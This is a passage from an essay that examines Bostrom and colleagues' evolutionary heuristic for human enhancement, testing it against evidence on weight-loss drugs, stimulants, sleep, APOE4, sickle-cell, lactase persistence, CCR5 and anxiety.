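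Caesarean section changes this trade-off, since a surgeon can deliver a baby whose head wouldn't fit through the mother's pelvis. Bostrom and colleagues say that modern obstetrics only "partly" removes the constraint, which is right, because the operation carries risks, including for later pregnancies, and many women still give birth far from an operating theatre. If a treatment made heads larger before birth, families who used it would come to depend on surgery.

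The pelvis may also not have been the limit. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed in 2012 that human babies are born when they are because the fetus is about to need more energy than its mother's metabolism can provide. If they are right, caesareans leave the main constraint in place. More food may not remove it either, because the limit would be how fast a woman's body can turn food into energy. Prolonging brain growth in infancy therefore looks the most promising of the three proposals, since it avoids both the pelvis and the mother's metabolism. It would still interfere with the timing of brain development, which might cause problems unrelated to calories.

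### Appetite and the weight-loss drugs

Fat storage is a case of changed demand. It is also a useful test of the method, because we can compare what Bostrom and colleagues wrote in 2021 with what happened next. They reasoned that people evolved to crave rich food and store the surplus because the next meal was uncertain. Where food is reliable, they argued, lowering appetite or the body's target for stored fat should be able to do good without a terrible hidden drawback. They admitted that the challenge could not explain why so much investment had achieved so little, but they thought it gave some hope that a solution was possible with technology not much more advanced than what existed.

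In June 2021 American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss. The drug imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after meals, and binds to receptors in the brain that help regulate hunger. Mogensen explains in *Blockbuster retatrutide trial signals a ‘new high-water mark’ for weight-loss drugs* that tirzepatide also acts on the receptors for a second hormone, GIP, and that the experimental drug retatrutide acts on both and on the glucagon receptor. Fierce Biotech's *Lilly’s triple-G drug helps patients lose roughly a quarter of weight* gives the best results as a loss of 18.7% of body weight with semaglutide and 20.9% with tirzepatide, though these come from separate trials and are only roughly comparable.

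The main retatrutide trial, TRIUMPH-1, ran for 80 weeks. Eli Lilly, which makes the drug and paid for the trial, randomly assigned 2,339 adults to one of three doses or a placebo, without telling them or their doctors which they were getting. Participants on the highest dose lost an average of 25.0% of their weight, against 3.9% on placebo, according to Psychiatric News' *Retatrutide Reduced Pain, Sleep Apnea in Adults With Obesity* (2026). The company's announcement, Eli Lilly's *Lilly's triple agonist, retatrutide, delivered powerful weight loss* (2026), leads with a loss of 28.3%, an estimate for people who keep taking the drug and use no other weight-loss treatment. The 25.0% figure includes people who stopped taking the drug or used another treatment, so it is the better guide to what a doctor should expect.

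Side effects were common. On the highest dose, 42% of participants had nausea (15% on placebo), 25% vomited (5% on placebo), and 12.5% had dysesthesia, an unpleasant or abnormal sense of touch, which was rare on placebo. Side effects led 11.3% to stop treatment, compared with 4.9% on placebo. Randy Seeley, an obesity researcher who has consulted for Lilly and whom Mogensen interviewed, warns that very rapid weight loss can also cause gallstones, and that people who eat very little may not get enough vitamins and minerals.

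Weight loss in other groups was smaller but still large by any earlier standard. Fierce Biotech's *Lilly’s triple-G drug hits 22.6% weight loss* reports losses of 20.8% in people with type 2 diabetes and 22.6% in people with severe obesity and cardiovascular disease, both calculated in the more flattering way. The trial in people with cardiovascular disease did not establish that retatrutide prevents heart attacks and similar events, and Lilly says this is because fewer of them occurred than it expected. The newest results, from November 2026, are for people with obesity and arthritic knees. IBTimes Australia's *Lilly's Retatrutide Eases Knee Osteoarthritis Pain and Improves Function* (2026) reports that in one trial knee pain fell by almost 4 points on a ten-point scale with the drug and by about 2 with placebo. Regulators had not yet approved retatrutide.

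When people stop taking these drugs, they regain much of the weight. *Do Patients Receiving GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Weight Loss Require Structured Dietetic* describes a trial of tirzepatide in which participants lost 20.9% of their weight in 36 weeks. Those whom researchers then switched to placebo regained 14.0% over the following year. Someone who started at 100 kg would have gone down to 79 kg and back up to 90 kg, while someone who stayed on the drug would have reached about 75 kg. *Post-cessation Weight Regain After Weight Management Medications* pools 17 studies and finds an average regain of 7.2% of body weight in about a year, with big differences between drugs. In one set of patients, more than half had stopped within a year.

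This evidence is at least consistent with the evolutionary heuristic. The drugs can strongly suppress appetite, and nothing found so far suggests that they seriously damage any other faculty. People regain weight after stopping, which also fits the idea that the body defends a level of fat too high for modern life, and that the drugs override this defence only while people take them.

But the support is weak. An observation is good evidence for a theory only if the theory made it much more likely than it would otherwise have been. Bostrom and colleagues said that a solution "may be available", so if every obesity drug had failed, they could have said that nobody had found the right one yet. By 2021 pharmacologists had a much better reason to expect success, because semaglutide was already working in large trials. They had developed it through research on diabetes and gut hormones, without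 needing a theory about our ancestral environment.

Another problem with counting it as a success is that Lilly was testing a treatment on patients. The participants in TRIUMPH-1 had an average body mass index of 40, and only 2% of them began below 30, the threshold for obesity. These trials provide little evidence on whether healthy people of ordinary weight would benefit from a smaller appetite, which is the question the challenge was meant for.

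The drugs help explain the earlier failures. The challenge concerns only the trait, here a lower appetite, which diet pills and weight-loss clubs mostly couldn't produce. A fair test of the heuristic would classify many proposed drugs in advance by how well they meet the challenge, then check whether those that meet it have fewer hidden harms.

### Sleep and stimulants

Sleep is a harder case because saving energy is only one of its functions. In deep sleep, parts of the brain use glucose at about half their resting waking rate, according to the supply-limited framework paper. If the whole brain did this for eight hours a night, and used 400 kilocalories a day including sleep, it would save about 80 kilocalories. The muscles save some more, but the total is trivial when food is plentiful.

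A sleeping animal can't eat, look after its young or notice a predator, so it would be surprising if selection had kept sleep in so many species just to save the energy in a slice of bread. Sleep also helps people consolidate memories, and going without it damages attention and mood, though researchers disagree about what else it does. Food has become cheaper, but we have no reason to think that what the brain does during sleep has become less necessary.

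People take stimulants to focus as well as to stay awake, and the story about distractibility and predators suggests that sharper focus could suit modern office work. Trials in healthy people are partly encouraging. *The impact of neuroscience on society* finds fairly consistent benefits of amphetamine and methylphenidate for learning, mainly when researchers test recall after a delay. *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking* (Müller, Rowe and colleagues, 2013) notes that modafinil improved healthy volunteers' performance in earlier studies, mostly on tests of executive functions such as planning.

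A more recent trial used a task closer to difficult everyday work, with less encouraging results. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy young adults methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, with a separate session for each, at least a week apart. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew which capsule was which. In each session the volunteers saw 10 or 12 items of different weights and values, and had to find the most valuable combination that a knapsack could hold. There are too many combinations to try them all, so a systematic approach helps.

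The volunteers found the best combination about half the time, whether they took a drug or placebo, with no significant difference between the two. On the drugs, the average value of what they packed fell slightly, even though they worked harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with placebo. They also moved more items in and out, and each move added less value. People who were better than average on placebo tended to be worse than average on a drug, apparently because they started with a more haphazard selection and had to correct it.

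The trial tested a single dose of each drug on one kind of puzzle, in people who had not used such drugs before. With modafinil, the fall in the value of each move was statistically significant, but the increase in effort was not. So we can't conclude from the trial that stimulants are useless, or learn anything from it about their effects on tired people. But it casts some doubt on the idea that by concentrating harder we would lose only a watchfulness we no longer need. Bowman and colleagues found that people became less methodical, and someone working on a spreadsheet still needs to be methodical.

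Some people seem to inherit a need for less sleep. In 2009 Ying-Hui Fu's group at the University of California, San Francisco, described a mother and daughter with a rare variant of the gene DEC2. Both slept a little over six hours a night, about two hours less than relatives without the variant, and seemed unharmed. The group later linked variants in other genes to short sleep in other families. These people apparently need less sleep, whereas modafinil may only stop its user from noticing the need.

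However, if one small mutation can safely give a person two more waking hours a day, the challenge applies again, because selection could evidently produce the trait and yet it is rare. The trait may have a drawback that nobody has found in the few families studied, or it may have appeared too recently to spread. The effect may also be smaller than it looks, since researchers found these families because they contained short sleepers, which makes it easy to overestimate what a variant does. When Michael Weedon and colleagues looked in 2022 for such variants in genetic data from almost 192,000 people, the carriers they found did not sleep unusually little. Inherited short sleep is a good reason to study sleep further, but at present it is a weak basis for developing a drug.

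### How much of this is guesswork?

Stephen Jay Gould asked in 1997 how anybody could know in detail what small bands of people were doing in Africa two million years ago. That is a fair question about every argument of this kind, since each compares the present with a past that nobody observed. Some of these arguments depend on much more knowledge of that past than others do.

The argument about brain energy rests on few assumptions. Physiologists can measure how much energy a brain uses today, and every animal has to spend time and run risks to get food. The argument doesn't require frequent famine, which matters because J. Colette Berbesque and colleagues reported in 2014 that recent hunter-gatherers had suffered less famine than farmers in comparable habitats. The birth canal argument is harder to establish. Nobody doubts that obstructed births killed people, but Dunsworth disputes that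 they were what kept brains from growing larger.

Two evolutionary explanations of body fat disagree about the past, but neither gives a well-fed person much reason to fear a smaller appetite. The usual explanation, which the geneticist James Neel suggested in 1962, is that famines favoured genes for storing fat. If so, we store it for a danger that has mostly passed. The biologist John Speakman replies that if famine had selected for such genes strongly and for long enough, nearly everyone would have them and would now be fat. He thinks that predators once kept our ancestors lean, and that when people learned to defend themselves, genes for fatness could accumulate by chance. If he is right, some of us store fat for no useful purpose.

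The argument for drugs that improve focus depends almost entirely on guesswork. We could not learn from skeletons or metabolic measurements whether predators are the reason we are distractible. The argument also assumes that we would lose little else by concentrating harder, and the knapsack trial is evidence against this. For sleep, the missing information is about what the sleeping brain does today, which even a perfect record of life on the savannah would not provide.

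## What selection could not reach

A smaller appetite would probably have harmed a forager, so it isn't surprising that we lack one. But we also lack traits that might have helped our ancestors as much as they would help us, which limits on selection can explain. Bostrom and colleagues describe three classes of limit. Some traits need materials or mechanisms that no organism can make. Others lie beyond a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though some larger set of changes would improve it. Finally, some useful variants lag because they have had too few generations to spread. The classes overlap, since a population may need a very long time to get past a local optimum.

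Powell and Buchanan treat constraints like these as a general reason to favour genetic modification. But a constraint supports a proposal to engineer a particular trait only if it stopped selection from producing that trait, and several of the standard examples are doubtful.

### Materials and mechanisms

No organism is known to make diamond. Some bacteria produce microscopic metal crystals but cannot join them into a solid piece. Bostrom and colleagues therefore don't find it surprising that we lack diamond tooth enamel, a titanium skeleton or silicon chips in the brain. They also mention respirocytes, a theoretical design for artificial red blood cells that would let a person hold their breath for 3.8 hours. The design relies on materials and pressures that living cells can't manage.

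They add that the whole effect must have been out of selection's reach, not only our means of producing it. If selection could have produced the same effect in another way, we still have to explain why it didn't.

Their own examples don't clearly pass this test. Diamond enamel would make teeth last, but sharks replace their teeth throughout life and a rat's incisors never stop growing, so selection can keep an animal in good teeth without diamond. Whales can come close to holding their breath for 3.8 hours with natural red blood cells. In 2020 Nicola Quick and colleagues reported that a Cuvier's beaked whale had stayed under water for three hours and 42 minutes. Whales store large amounts of oxygen in their blood and muscles and use it slowly. Perhaps no animal of our size and metabolism could do the same, but anyone who relies on this limit would need to show that it exists.

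A narrower description of the effect may help. The body can already carry more oxygen by making more red cells, as it does at high altitude, but this thickens the blood and can strain the heart. Carrying more oxygen without thickening the blood might have been beyond the reach of selection. But we can make almost any effect look unreachable by describing it in enough detail, so the description should include only what we want from the enhancement.

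### Getting stuck

Selection can also miss a trait that an organism could build. Suppose the trait needs two particular mutations in the same gene, and each is harmful without the other. In a population of 10,000 people there are 20,000 copies of the gene. If each mutation arises in one copy in 100 million per generation, the chance that both arise in the same copy in a given generation is 20,000 × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸, or 2 in a trillion. On average, the pair would take 500 billion generations to arise this way.

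The wait is shorter if one mutation persists until the other appears. If each lowers fitness by 5% on its own, the average wait falls to about 12 billion generations, which is still more than 20 times the age of the universe. A genetic engineer who knew the combination was useful could make both changes at once. She would still need good evidence that the intermediate steps were harmful, since otherwise the mutations could have spread through selection one at a time.

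Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the idea with the appendix. It easily becomes infected, and appendicitis can kill a young person without surgery or antibiotics. They suggest that our ancestors might have been better off without an appendix. But a smaller appendix carries a higher risk of appendicitis, so each step in gradually shrinking it would have made things worse.

Recent research casts doubt on the assumption that the appendix was a liability. According to *Correlation between the presence of a cecal appendix and reduced diarrhea severity*, the appendix evolved independently several times among mammals and has rarely disappeared. Its repeated evolution is better evidence that it does something useful than its persistence is, because a harmful organ that selection couldn't shrink would also tend to persist. The appendix may shelter gut bacteria during diarrhoea so that they can recolonise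 the bowel afterwards. Evidence from patients is mixed. *Mucosal Immunity and the Gut-Microbiota-Brain-Axis in Neuroimmune Disease* describes one study in which people who still had an appendix were less likely to have repeat *C. difficile* infections, and others that suggest the opposite.

The largest recent study of what happens after the appendix is removed is Byars, Stearns and Boomsma (2026), *Childhood appendectomy is linked with higher digestive, respiratory, and genitourinary disease risk*. It uses health records for up to 1.07 million Danish children to compare those who had their appendix removed before age 12 with those who kept it. Between the ages of 12 and 30, the first group had a higher risk of disease in 23 of 25 categories. Their risk of infectious disease was 21% higher, or one extra diagnosis for every 39 operations. Their risk of inflammatory bowel disease was 42% lower,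 but the disease is so rare that this meant only one fewer case for about every 926 operations.

These associations may not be effects of the surgery. Children who get appendicitis may already be more prone to infection or inflammation, and Byars and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of the operation from those of the illness that led to it. An increase in almost every category seems at least as likely to reflect a prior difference between the children as the loss of one small organ.

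They also note that appendicitis seems to be more common in industrial societies than in many traditional ones, perhaps because of diet and sanitation. If foragers rarely got appendicitis and often had diarrhoea, the appendix may have been worth having in the ancestral environment. In that case selection was never stuck at a local optimum, and the appendix is an example of a changed trade-off. Removing a healthy appendix might still benefit some people today, but the local-optimum argument gives us little reason to think so.

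### One variant with two effects

Selection can get stuck on a single gene variant as well. In antagonistic pleiotropy, one variant has both a beneficial and a harmful effect, so selection keeps the harm along with the benefit. Other genes that cancel the harm may evolve, but this can take a long time.

The standard example of a harmful variant that selection has not removed is APOE4, a form of a gene for a protein that transports fats. It raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and heart disease, yet its frequency ranges from 5% to 45% across populations. Most of the harm comes after people have had their children, so it has little effect on fitness, and even a small benefit early in life could outweigh it.

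Researchers have looked for such a benefit among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, where infections are common and few people use contraception. Trumble, Charifson and colleagues studied 795 Tsimane women in *Apolipoprotein-ε4 is associated with higher fecundity in a natural fertility population* (2023). Women with at least one copy of APOE4 had 0.3 to 0.5 more children than women with none, and had their first child about 0.8 years earlier. The estimate for women with two copies was 1.4 to 2.1 extra children, but it is very uncertain because there were only about a dozen of them.

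The fertility benefit of APOE4 may depend on infection. *Effect of APOE ε4 allele on survival and fertility* reports that in Ghana, women with APOE4 had more children if they were exposed to high levels of pathogens. Bartecka, Galbarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Apolipoprotein E Polymorphism and Reproductive Patterns Among Postreproductive Women*, found no significant advantage among 360 women in rural Poland. These women had 4.1 children on average, so widespread contraception probably doesn't explain the result. Bartecka and colleagues suggest that the variant may help only where infections are common or food is short.

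Studies of thinking and memory are harder to reconcile. *Do APOE4 and long COVID-19 increase the risk for neurodegenerative diseases* reports that among children who had frequent diarrhoea, APOE4 carriers did better on tests, but that no such link appears in rich countries. In a long-running British study, *The association of APOE ε4 with cognitive function*, people with one copy did better on two tests when younger and worse on several when older. *Impact of APOE, Klotho, and sex on cognitive decline with aging* found an early advantage only in women with two copies. Yet the review *Impact of genetic predisposition to late-onset neurodegenerative diseases on early life outcomes* cites studies in which young carriers had slightly lower IQs and slightly poorer results in education.

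Bostrom and colleagues suggest giving people APOE4 for its early benefits and then removing or silencing it later in life. Current evidence supports only the removal. Where water is clean and food is plentiful, there is little reason to add APOE4 in childhood. If a treatment could safely silence it, the main question would be whether people lost anything worth having, and most people in rich countries may not. Here too, the strongest case for intervening is that the trade-off has changed.

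### Why everyone can't be a carrier

The sickle-cell variant is a better example of a limit, because the obstacle is inheritance. The variant changes haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. One copy gives considerable protection against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell disease. Biologists call it heterozygote advantage when people with one copy of a variant have higher fitness than people with none or two.

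As an illustration, suppose that people without the variant lose 15% of their fitness to malaria, and those with two copies lose 90% to the disease. The variant's frequency, q, stops changing when an average copy of it does as well as an average copy of the normal form. A normal copy has a chance of 1 − q of being paired with another normal one, and its carrier then loses 15%. A sickle copy has a chance of q of being paired with another sickle copy, and its carrier then loses 90%. At equilibrium,

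0.15(1 − q) = 0.9q, so q = 0.15/1.05 = 1/7, or about 14%.

Of every 49 babies, 36 have no copy of the variant, 12 have one and 1 has two, so about 2% are born with the disease. Average fitness is lower than in a population made up only of carriers by (36 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.9)/49, or about 13%. Most of this loss comes from people with no copy, who have no protection against malaria.

Selection can't improve on this by making everyone a carrier. A child of two carriers has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies and a one in four chance of inheriting none. If everyone were a carrier, average fitness would be 26% lower in the next generation.

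Estimates from real populations are of a similar size. *1LocusSim a mobile-friendly simulator for teaching population genetics* uses the same 15% loss of fitness for non-carriers in high-malaria regions of Africa, treats the disease as always fatal without modern care, and gets an equilibrium frequency of 13%. The variant can be more common. *On the feasibility of malaria hypothesis* reports that in some African groups up to 40% of people have one copy and 4% have the disease, which gives a frequency of 24%. For that to be the equilibrium, with the disease still lowering fitness by 90%, non-carriers would have to lose about 28% of their fitness. Malaria alone might not cause so large a loss, and *The effect on the equilibrium sickle cell allele frequency* considers whether the variant also protects against other infections.

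The pattern also occurs in traits unrelated to malaria. *Heterozygote Advantage for Fecundity* reports that ewes with one copy of a mutation called Inverdale have more surviving lambs than ewes without it, while ewes with two copies have no lambs. Their measured fitnesses predict a frequency of about 11% for the mutation.

Parents could use genetic screening to choose embryos with exactly one sickle copy, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest. Each generation would have to repeat the screening, because two carriers can still produce embryos with no, one or two sickle copies. A drug that reproduced the protection would avoid this problem, and haemoglobin C, another variant of the same gene, might too. Gonçalves, Gupta and Penman (2016), in *Sickle haemoglobin, haemoglobin C and malaria mortality feedbacks*, note that haemoglobin C also gives substantial protection and that two copies cause a much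 milder disorder, yet the sickle variant is far more widespread. Sickle carriers may be better protected, which would have helped the variant spread faster. Also, where sickle is already common, a rare copy of haemoglobin C will often be paired with a sickle copy, a combination that causes disease. Engineers could give everyone two copies of haemoglobin C without going through a period when many people have one copy of each.

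All these changes meet the challenge, but they are improvements only where malaria is a danger. In a city without malaria, it is best to have no copies of the sickle-cell variant.

### The peacock's tail

Sometimes a population is stuck because each animal's best strategy depends on what the others do. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rival strategy can spread once the whole population has adopted it. Peacocks have huge tails because peahens prefer them, and a peahen that chose a plainer mate would have sons that attracted fewer females.

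Suppose a long tail lowers a male's chance of surviving to breed from 90% to 80%, and females always choose the male with the longest tail. If all males had short tails, they would share matings as equally as if all had long tails, and more of them would survive. But a single short-tailed male among long-tailed rivals would hardly ever mate, so selection removes his variant. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the species would probably have been better off if males had a way to show their quality that was less harmful to their survival.

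They may be right, but a less burdensome display is easier to fake. If only healthy males can grow and carry a large tail, its burden makes it a reliable sign of health. A replacement would have to give females the same information.

A more practical difficulty in applying the idea to people is that a change may help everyone if everyone makes it but harm a person who makes it alone. This kind of limit can justify a coordinated change without giving any individual a reason to go first. It can also explain why a population contains a stable mixture of types, as in the sickle-cell equilibrium. Bostrom and colleagues mention a more speculative suggestion, that sociopathy persisted among our ancestors because cheating benefits the cheat when cheats are rare but not when they are common.

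### How long a useful variant takes to spread

Even when every copy of a variant helps, it spreads slowly at first. Suppose each copy raises fitness by a proportion s, such as 0.001 for a 0.1% advantage. If p is the variant's frequency, selection multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by about 1 + s in each generation. The number of generations it takes to go from a frequency of p₀ to p₁ is therefore approximately

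(1/s) ln[p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))].

A variant with a selection coefficient of s = 0.001 takes 1,000 × ln(9,999), or about 9,200, generations to rise from 0.01% to 50%. At 25 years per generation, that is about 230,000 years, which is longer than the 200,000 years that Bostrom and colleagues take as the minimum span of the human ancestral environment.

They give the same figure of 9,200 generations but attach it to a "recessive" mutation, which is a mistake. A recessive variant has its effect only in people with two copies. At a frequency of 0.01%, only one person in 100 million has two copies, so selection has almost nothing to work on. The time is then

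(1/s) [1/p₀ − 1/p₁ + ln(p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁)))],

which comes to about 10 million generations, or 250 million years. In practice, a recessive variant this rare would be at the mercy of chance.

Chance matters for other new variants too, because a mutation begins as a single copy. A beneficial mutation survives with a probability of roughly 2s, so with s = 0.001 about 998 in 1,000 are lost. In our population of 10,000, a particular mutation would arise about once in 5,000 generations and would have to arise about 500 times before it took hold. That would take about 2.5 million generations, far longer than the mutation would then take to spread. Often many different mutations could produce a similar trait, which greatly shortens the wait. Chance also lets slightly harmful mutations persist, which matters for intelligence.

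Researchers can now use ancient DNA to measure how strong selection has been. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They identified 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly favoured one variant over another. The median advantage was 0.86% for people with two copies of the favoured variant compared with people with none, or about 0.43% per copy. At that rate, a variant takes about 2,100 generations, or 54,000 years, to rise in frequency from 0.01% to 50%. But the method detects strong selection most easily, so most useful variants probably spread more slowly.

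The formula also assumes that a variant's advantage stays the same, but it often changes. Akbari and colleagues estimate that about a third of the favoured variants are new forms that are ten times older than they would be if selection had always been as strong as it was in the period studied. Some variants became more common and then rarer. One version of the gene TYK2 went from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since dropped to about 3%. People with two copies are extremely vulnerable to tuberculosis, so the spread of that disease may explain the drop.

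Lag is another possible explanation of APOE4, which may have no hidden benefit and may just not have been fully replaced yet. APOE4 is the older form of the gene, and APOE3, now the most common, appeared about 220,000 years ago according to Bartecka and colleagues. If APOE3 began as one copy in 20,000 and had a constant advantage of 0.13%, it would have reached about 80% by now, which is close to its frequency in many European populations.

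### Milk

The usual example of a lag is lactase persistence, the adult ability to digest milk sugar. It has evolved at least five times, in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) notes that the main European variant was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe. According to *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele*, selection for it took place mostly between 3000 BC and AD 1200, and by the end of that period 72% of a medieval German sample had the trait. If the variant began the period at a frequency of 1%, it must have had an advantage of about 3%, about 30 times that in the worked example.

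Researchers have disagreed about where such a large advantage came from. *Impact of Selection and Demography on the Diffusion of Lactase Persistence* (Gerbault, Moret and colleagues, 2009) describes two older explanations. Milk may have been a valuable food for herders, or it may have helped people in northern countries absorb calcium, since they got too little sunlight to make enough vitamin D.

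In 2022 Richard Evershed and colleagues tested whether milk drinking drove the spread of lactase persistence. They combined ancient DNA with nearly 7,000 traces of animal fat from prehistoric pottery. Europeans had used milk for thousands of years before the trait became common, and the amount they used did little to explain when and where it spread. Signs of famine and of exposure to disease explained it better. They suggest that milk usually gave people without the trait no worse than cramps and diarrhoea, but that diarrhoea could kill someone who was already starving or ill. This is plausible, though they measured famine and disease indirectly, through changes in population and settlement density.

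*The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* reports that selection near the lactase gene began thousands of years before the persistence variant appeared. Something else in that part of the genome must have been useful.

Lack of time only partly explains why most adults don't have lactase persistence. The trait would have been useless where people kept no dairy animals, and even where they did, people could consume dairy without it. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* explains that adults without the trait can drink modest amounts of milk, and that yogurt and cheese contain less milk sugar. Central Asian herders eat a lot of dairy food but mostly lack the trait, according to *Precision nutrition across climates*. None of this counts against the lactase pill, since neither lack of time nor lack of need implies that the trait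 is harmful.

### The price of protection

Bostrom and colleagues offer a rule for finding other enhancements of this kind. If a variant has a desirable effect, evolved recently, shows signs of positive selection and has not yet spread far, giving it to people would probably meet the challenge.

CCR5-Δ32 seems to fit this description. It is a broken version of the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter immune cells, and people with two copies are highly resistant to the virus. Akbari and colleagues find that its frequency rose from about 2% to about 8% between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago. That was long before HIV, and also before the Black Death, which researchers once thought was responsible. An earlier form of plague or another infection may have caused the rise.

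But the protein also helps immune cells reach a brain infected with West Nile virus. In 2006 William Glass and colleagues reported that people with two copies of the variant were about four times as common among white American patients with West Nile virus as in a comparison group. So someone who gains protection from HIV may lose some protection from West Nile, and whether that is worthwhile depends on where they live and how they might be exposed. Xinzhu Wei and Rasmus Nielsen claimed in 2019 that having two copies shortened people's lives in general, but they retracted the paper after errors in the genetic data were found, so the known harm is real but narrower than they had claimed.

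Most of the variant's rise also seems to have happened more than 2,000 years ago. It may be rare today because its advantage disappeared rather than because it needs more time to spread. The rule should therefore require evidence that selection still favours a variant, or at least a good account of why selection stopped favouring it.

Even strong and recent selection doesn't make a variant desirable. Akbari and colleagues found that the main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, in which gluten causes the immune system to damage the gut, rose in frequency from almost nothing to about 20% in the last 4,000 years. The variant presumably helped people survive some infection. If a scientist had discovered that benefit before the risk of coeliac disease, the variant would have looked like an excellent candidate for enhancement.

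In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to disable CCR5. His edits did not exactly reproduce the natural variant, so even a complete account of that variant's history would not have shown that they were safe. An adult taking a drug that blocks CCR5 can stop if West Nile virus reaches her town, but the twins cannot easily undo the edits.

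## When fitness and human values part

The coeliac variant spread because it helped its carriers reproduce, yet hardly anyone would choose to have it. Conversely, some traits we would choose would have left our ancestors with fewer descendants, so selection would have removed them whenever they appeared. Someone who proposes giving people such a trait can answer the challenge by appealing to value discordance. This answer holds even if conditions haven't changed and selection could have produced the trait.

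Value discordance can't account for the limits of many traits, because what we value overlaps with what helped our ancestors reproduce. Bostrom and colleagues give the examples of health, good eyesight, and musical talent, which probably attracted mates. If someone claims that a pill sharpens eyesight with no drawback, value discordance can't explain why our eyes are not already sharper. At most, the person could argue that selection improved sight only as far as it helped people have more offspring, and that we would like it improved further.

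### Good for whom?

A trait can be good for the person who has it, or good for other people or the world as a whole. Either kind of good can differ from what increases fitness.

Contraception is the clearest case of a benefit to the individual. It lets people decide whether and when to have children, and it lowers their fitness by working as intended. Bostrom and colleagues note that selection could eventually counteract this effect by giving people a stronger desire for children or an aversion to contraceptives.

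Their example of a benefit to others is a drug that makes people more compassionate. Suppose a forager gives away food that would have let her raise one more child, and a stranger uses it to raise three. The stranger's children aren't related to her, so her inclusive fitness changes by 3 × 0 − 1 = −1. Two more children survive overall, but selection works against the gene variant that made her generous. This was also true on the savannah, so the argument doesn't depend on the trade-off having changed since then.

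Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways in which greater compassion would have lowered fitness. A compassionate person can't threaten savage retaliation as credibly, may spare enemies who later attack again, and gives more help than others will ever repay. They think these same effects might make compassion good for everyone today. This is convincing for the unrepaid help but less so for the other two, because a spared enemy may attack the whole band, and a credible threat of retaliation can protect people who would never carry it out. So even when a trait lowers its owner's fitness, we still have to check that somebody else gains.

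### Naming the drawback

Anyone who defends an enhancement by appealing to value discordance must name the effect that would have reduced fitness and find it acceptable, as Bostrom and colleagues require for the memory pill. Without this condition, the seller of any drug could defend it by saying that fitness is not the same as happiness.

In 1999 Joe Tsien's group at Princeton engineered "Doogie" mice to make more of one part of a receptor that helps strengthen connections between brain cells. The mice learned faster and remembered longer on several tests. In 2001 Min Zhuo's group at Washington University reported that the mice also reacted more strongly to lasting inflammation, though not to brief painful stimuli. If a memory pill had the same effects in people, a student with healthy joints might accept it, but someone with arthritis would probably refuse.

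The drawback also has to be large enough to explain why the trait is missing. If better memory would have raised our ancestors' fitness by 2%, and the extra pain would have lowered it by only 0.5%, selection should still have favoured the change, and we would have to suspect a further drawback of at least 1.5%. Nobody has measured either figure, even in mice. The pain finding is a useful warning about this way of improving memory, but it may not explain why mice don't already have better memories.

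Raising happiness meets the same condition less easily than Bostrom and colleagues allow. Nesse (1998) writes in *Emotional disorders in evolutionary perspective* that emotions are "designed to maximize reproductive success, not happiness". People soon get used to good fortune and want more, which presumably kept our ancestors from becoming complacent. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that raising our usual level of happiness would meet the challenge. But complacency might be bad for us too. A contented person who stops practising the piano, or stays in a job she should leave, loses things she values as well as fitness. Reducing jealousy meets the condition better. Nesse and Ellsworth (2009) note in *Evolution, Emotions, and Emotional Disorders* that jealousy tends to increase reproductive success even though it may harm the jealous person's own interests.

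### Why so many alarms are false

Anxiety is unpleasant and plainly useful, so it is a good test of where fitness and well-being diverge. In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse considers a noise that might have come from a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and failing to flee from a real lion does damage equivalent to 10,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, it pays whenever

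probability of a lion × 10,000 > 100,

that is, whenever the probability is above 1%. Only the ratio matters, so 200 and 20,000 calories would give the same threshold. When the chance of a lion is exactly 1%, 99 flights in 100 are unnecessary, and the alarm system that produces them is working perfectly. We put up with smoke detectors that go off over burnt toast for the same reason.

The 99% false-alarm rate that Nesse gives for all responses holds only for noises right at the threshold. Suppose a woman hears 100 rustles, each with a 1% chance of being a lion, and 10 growls, each with a 90% chance. She flees 110 times, and on average 10 of those flights are from a lion, so about 91% are false alarms. Nesse's more detailed calculations in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* give a wide range of rates. If the threat does ten times as much harm as the response and half of the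 signals are real, 37% of responses are false alarms. If the threat does a thousand times as much harm and one signal in ten is real, the figure is 89%. It falls to 65% if the animal gets much better at telling real signals from noise.

Fitness and our own good diverge here because fear is bad for us but matters to fitness only through its effects on reproduction. False alarms alone don't show a divergence, since someone who wanted only to avoid lions with the least effort would design the same system. Suppose the terror of each flight is as bad for the woman as losing another 400 calories. Each flight is then as bad for her as losing 500, and it is worth fleeing only when the probability of a lion is above 5%. By her standards the alarm is too sensitive, and a drug that raised the threshold to 5% would have been good for her even on the savannah. An alarm that suits fitness can also be too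 insensitive for our own good. The death of a woman of seventy makes little difference to her fitness, but she may have every reason to avoid it.

### Drugs that lower anxiety

People can often take drugs that block pain, cough or anxiety without coming to harm, partly because most of the responses these drugs suppress are false alarms. *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* makes this point about painkillers. The body may also have other defences in reserve. Because false alarms are so common, the fact that a patient is suffering is poor evidence that the suffering is useful. Nesse warns doctors not to withhold treatment because of a simplified version of his theory.

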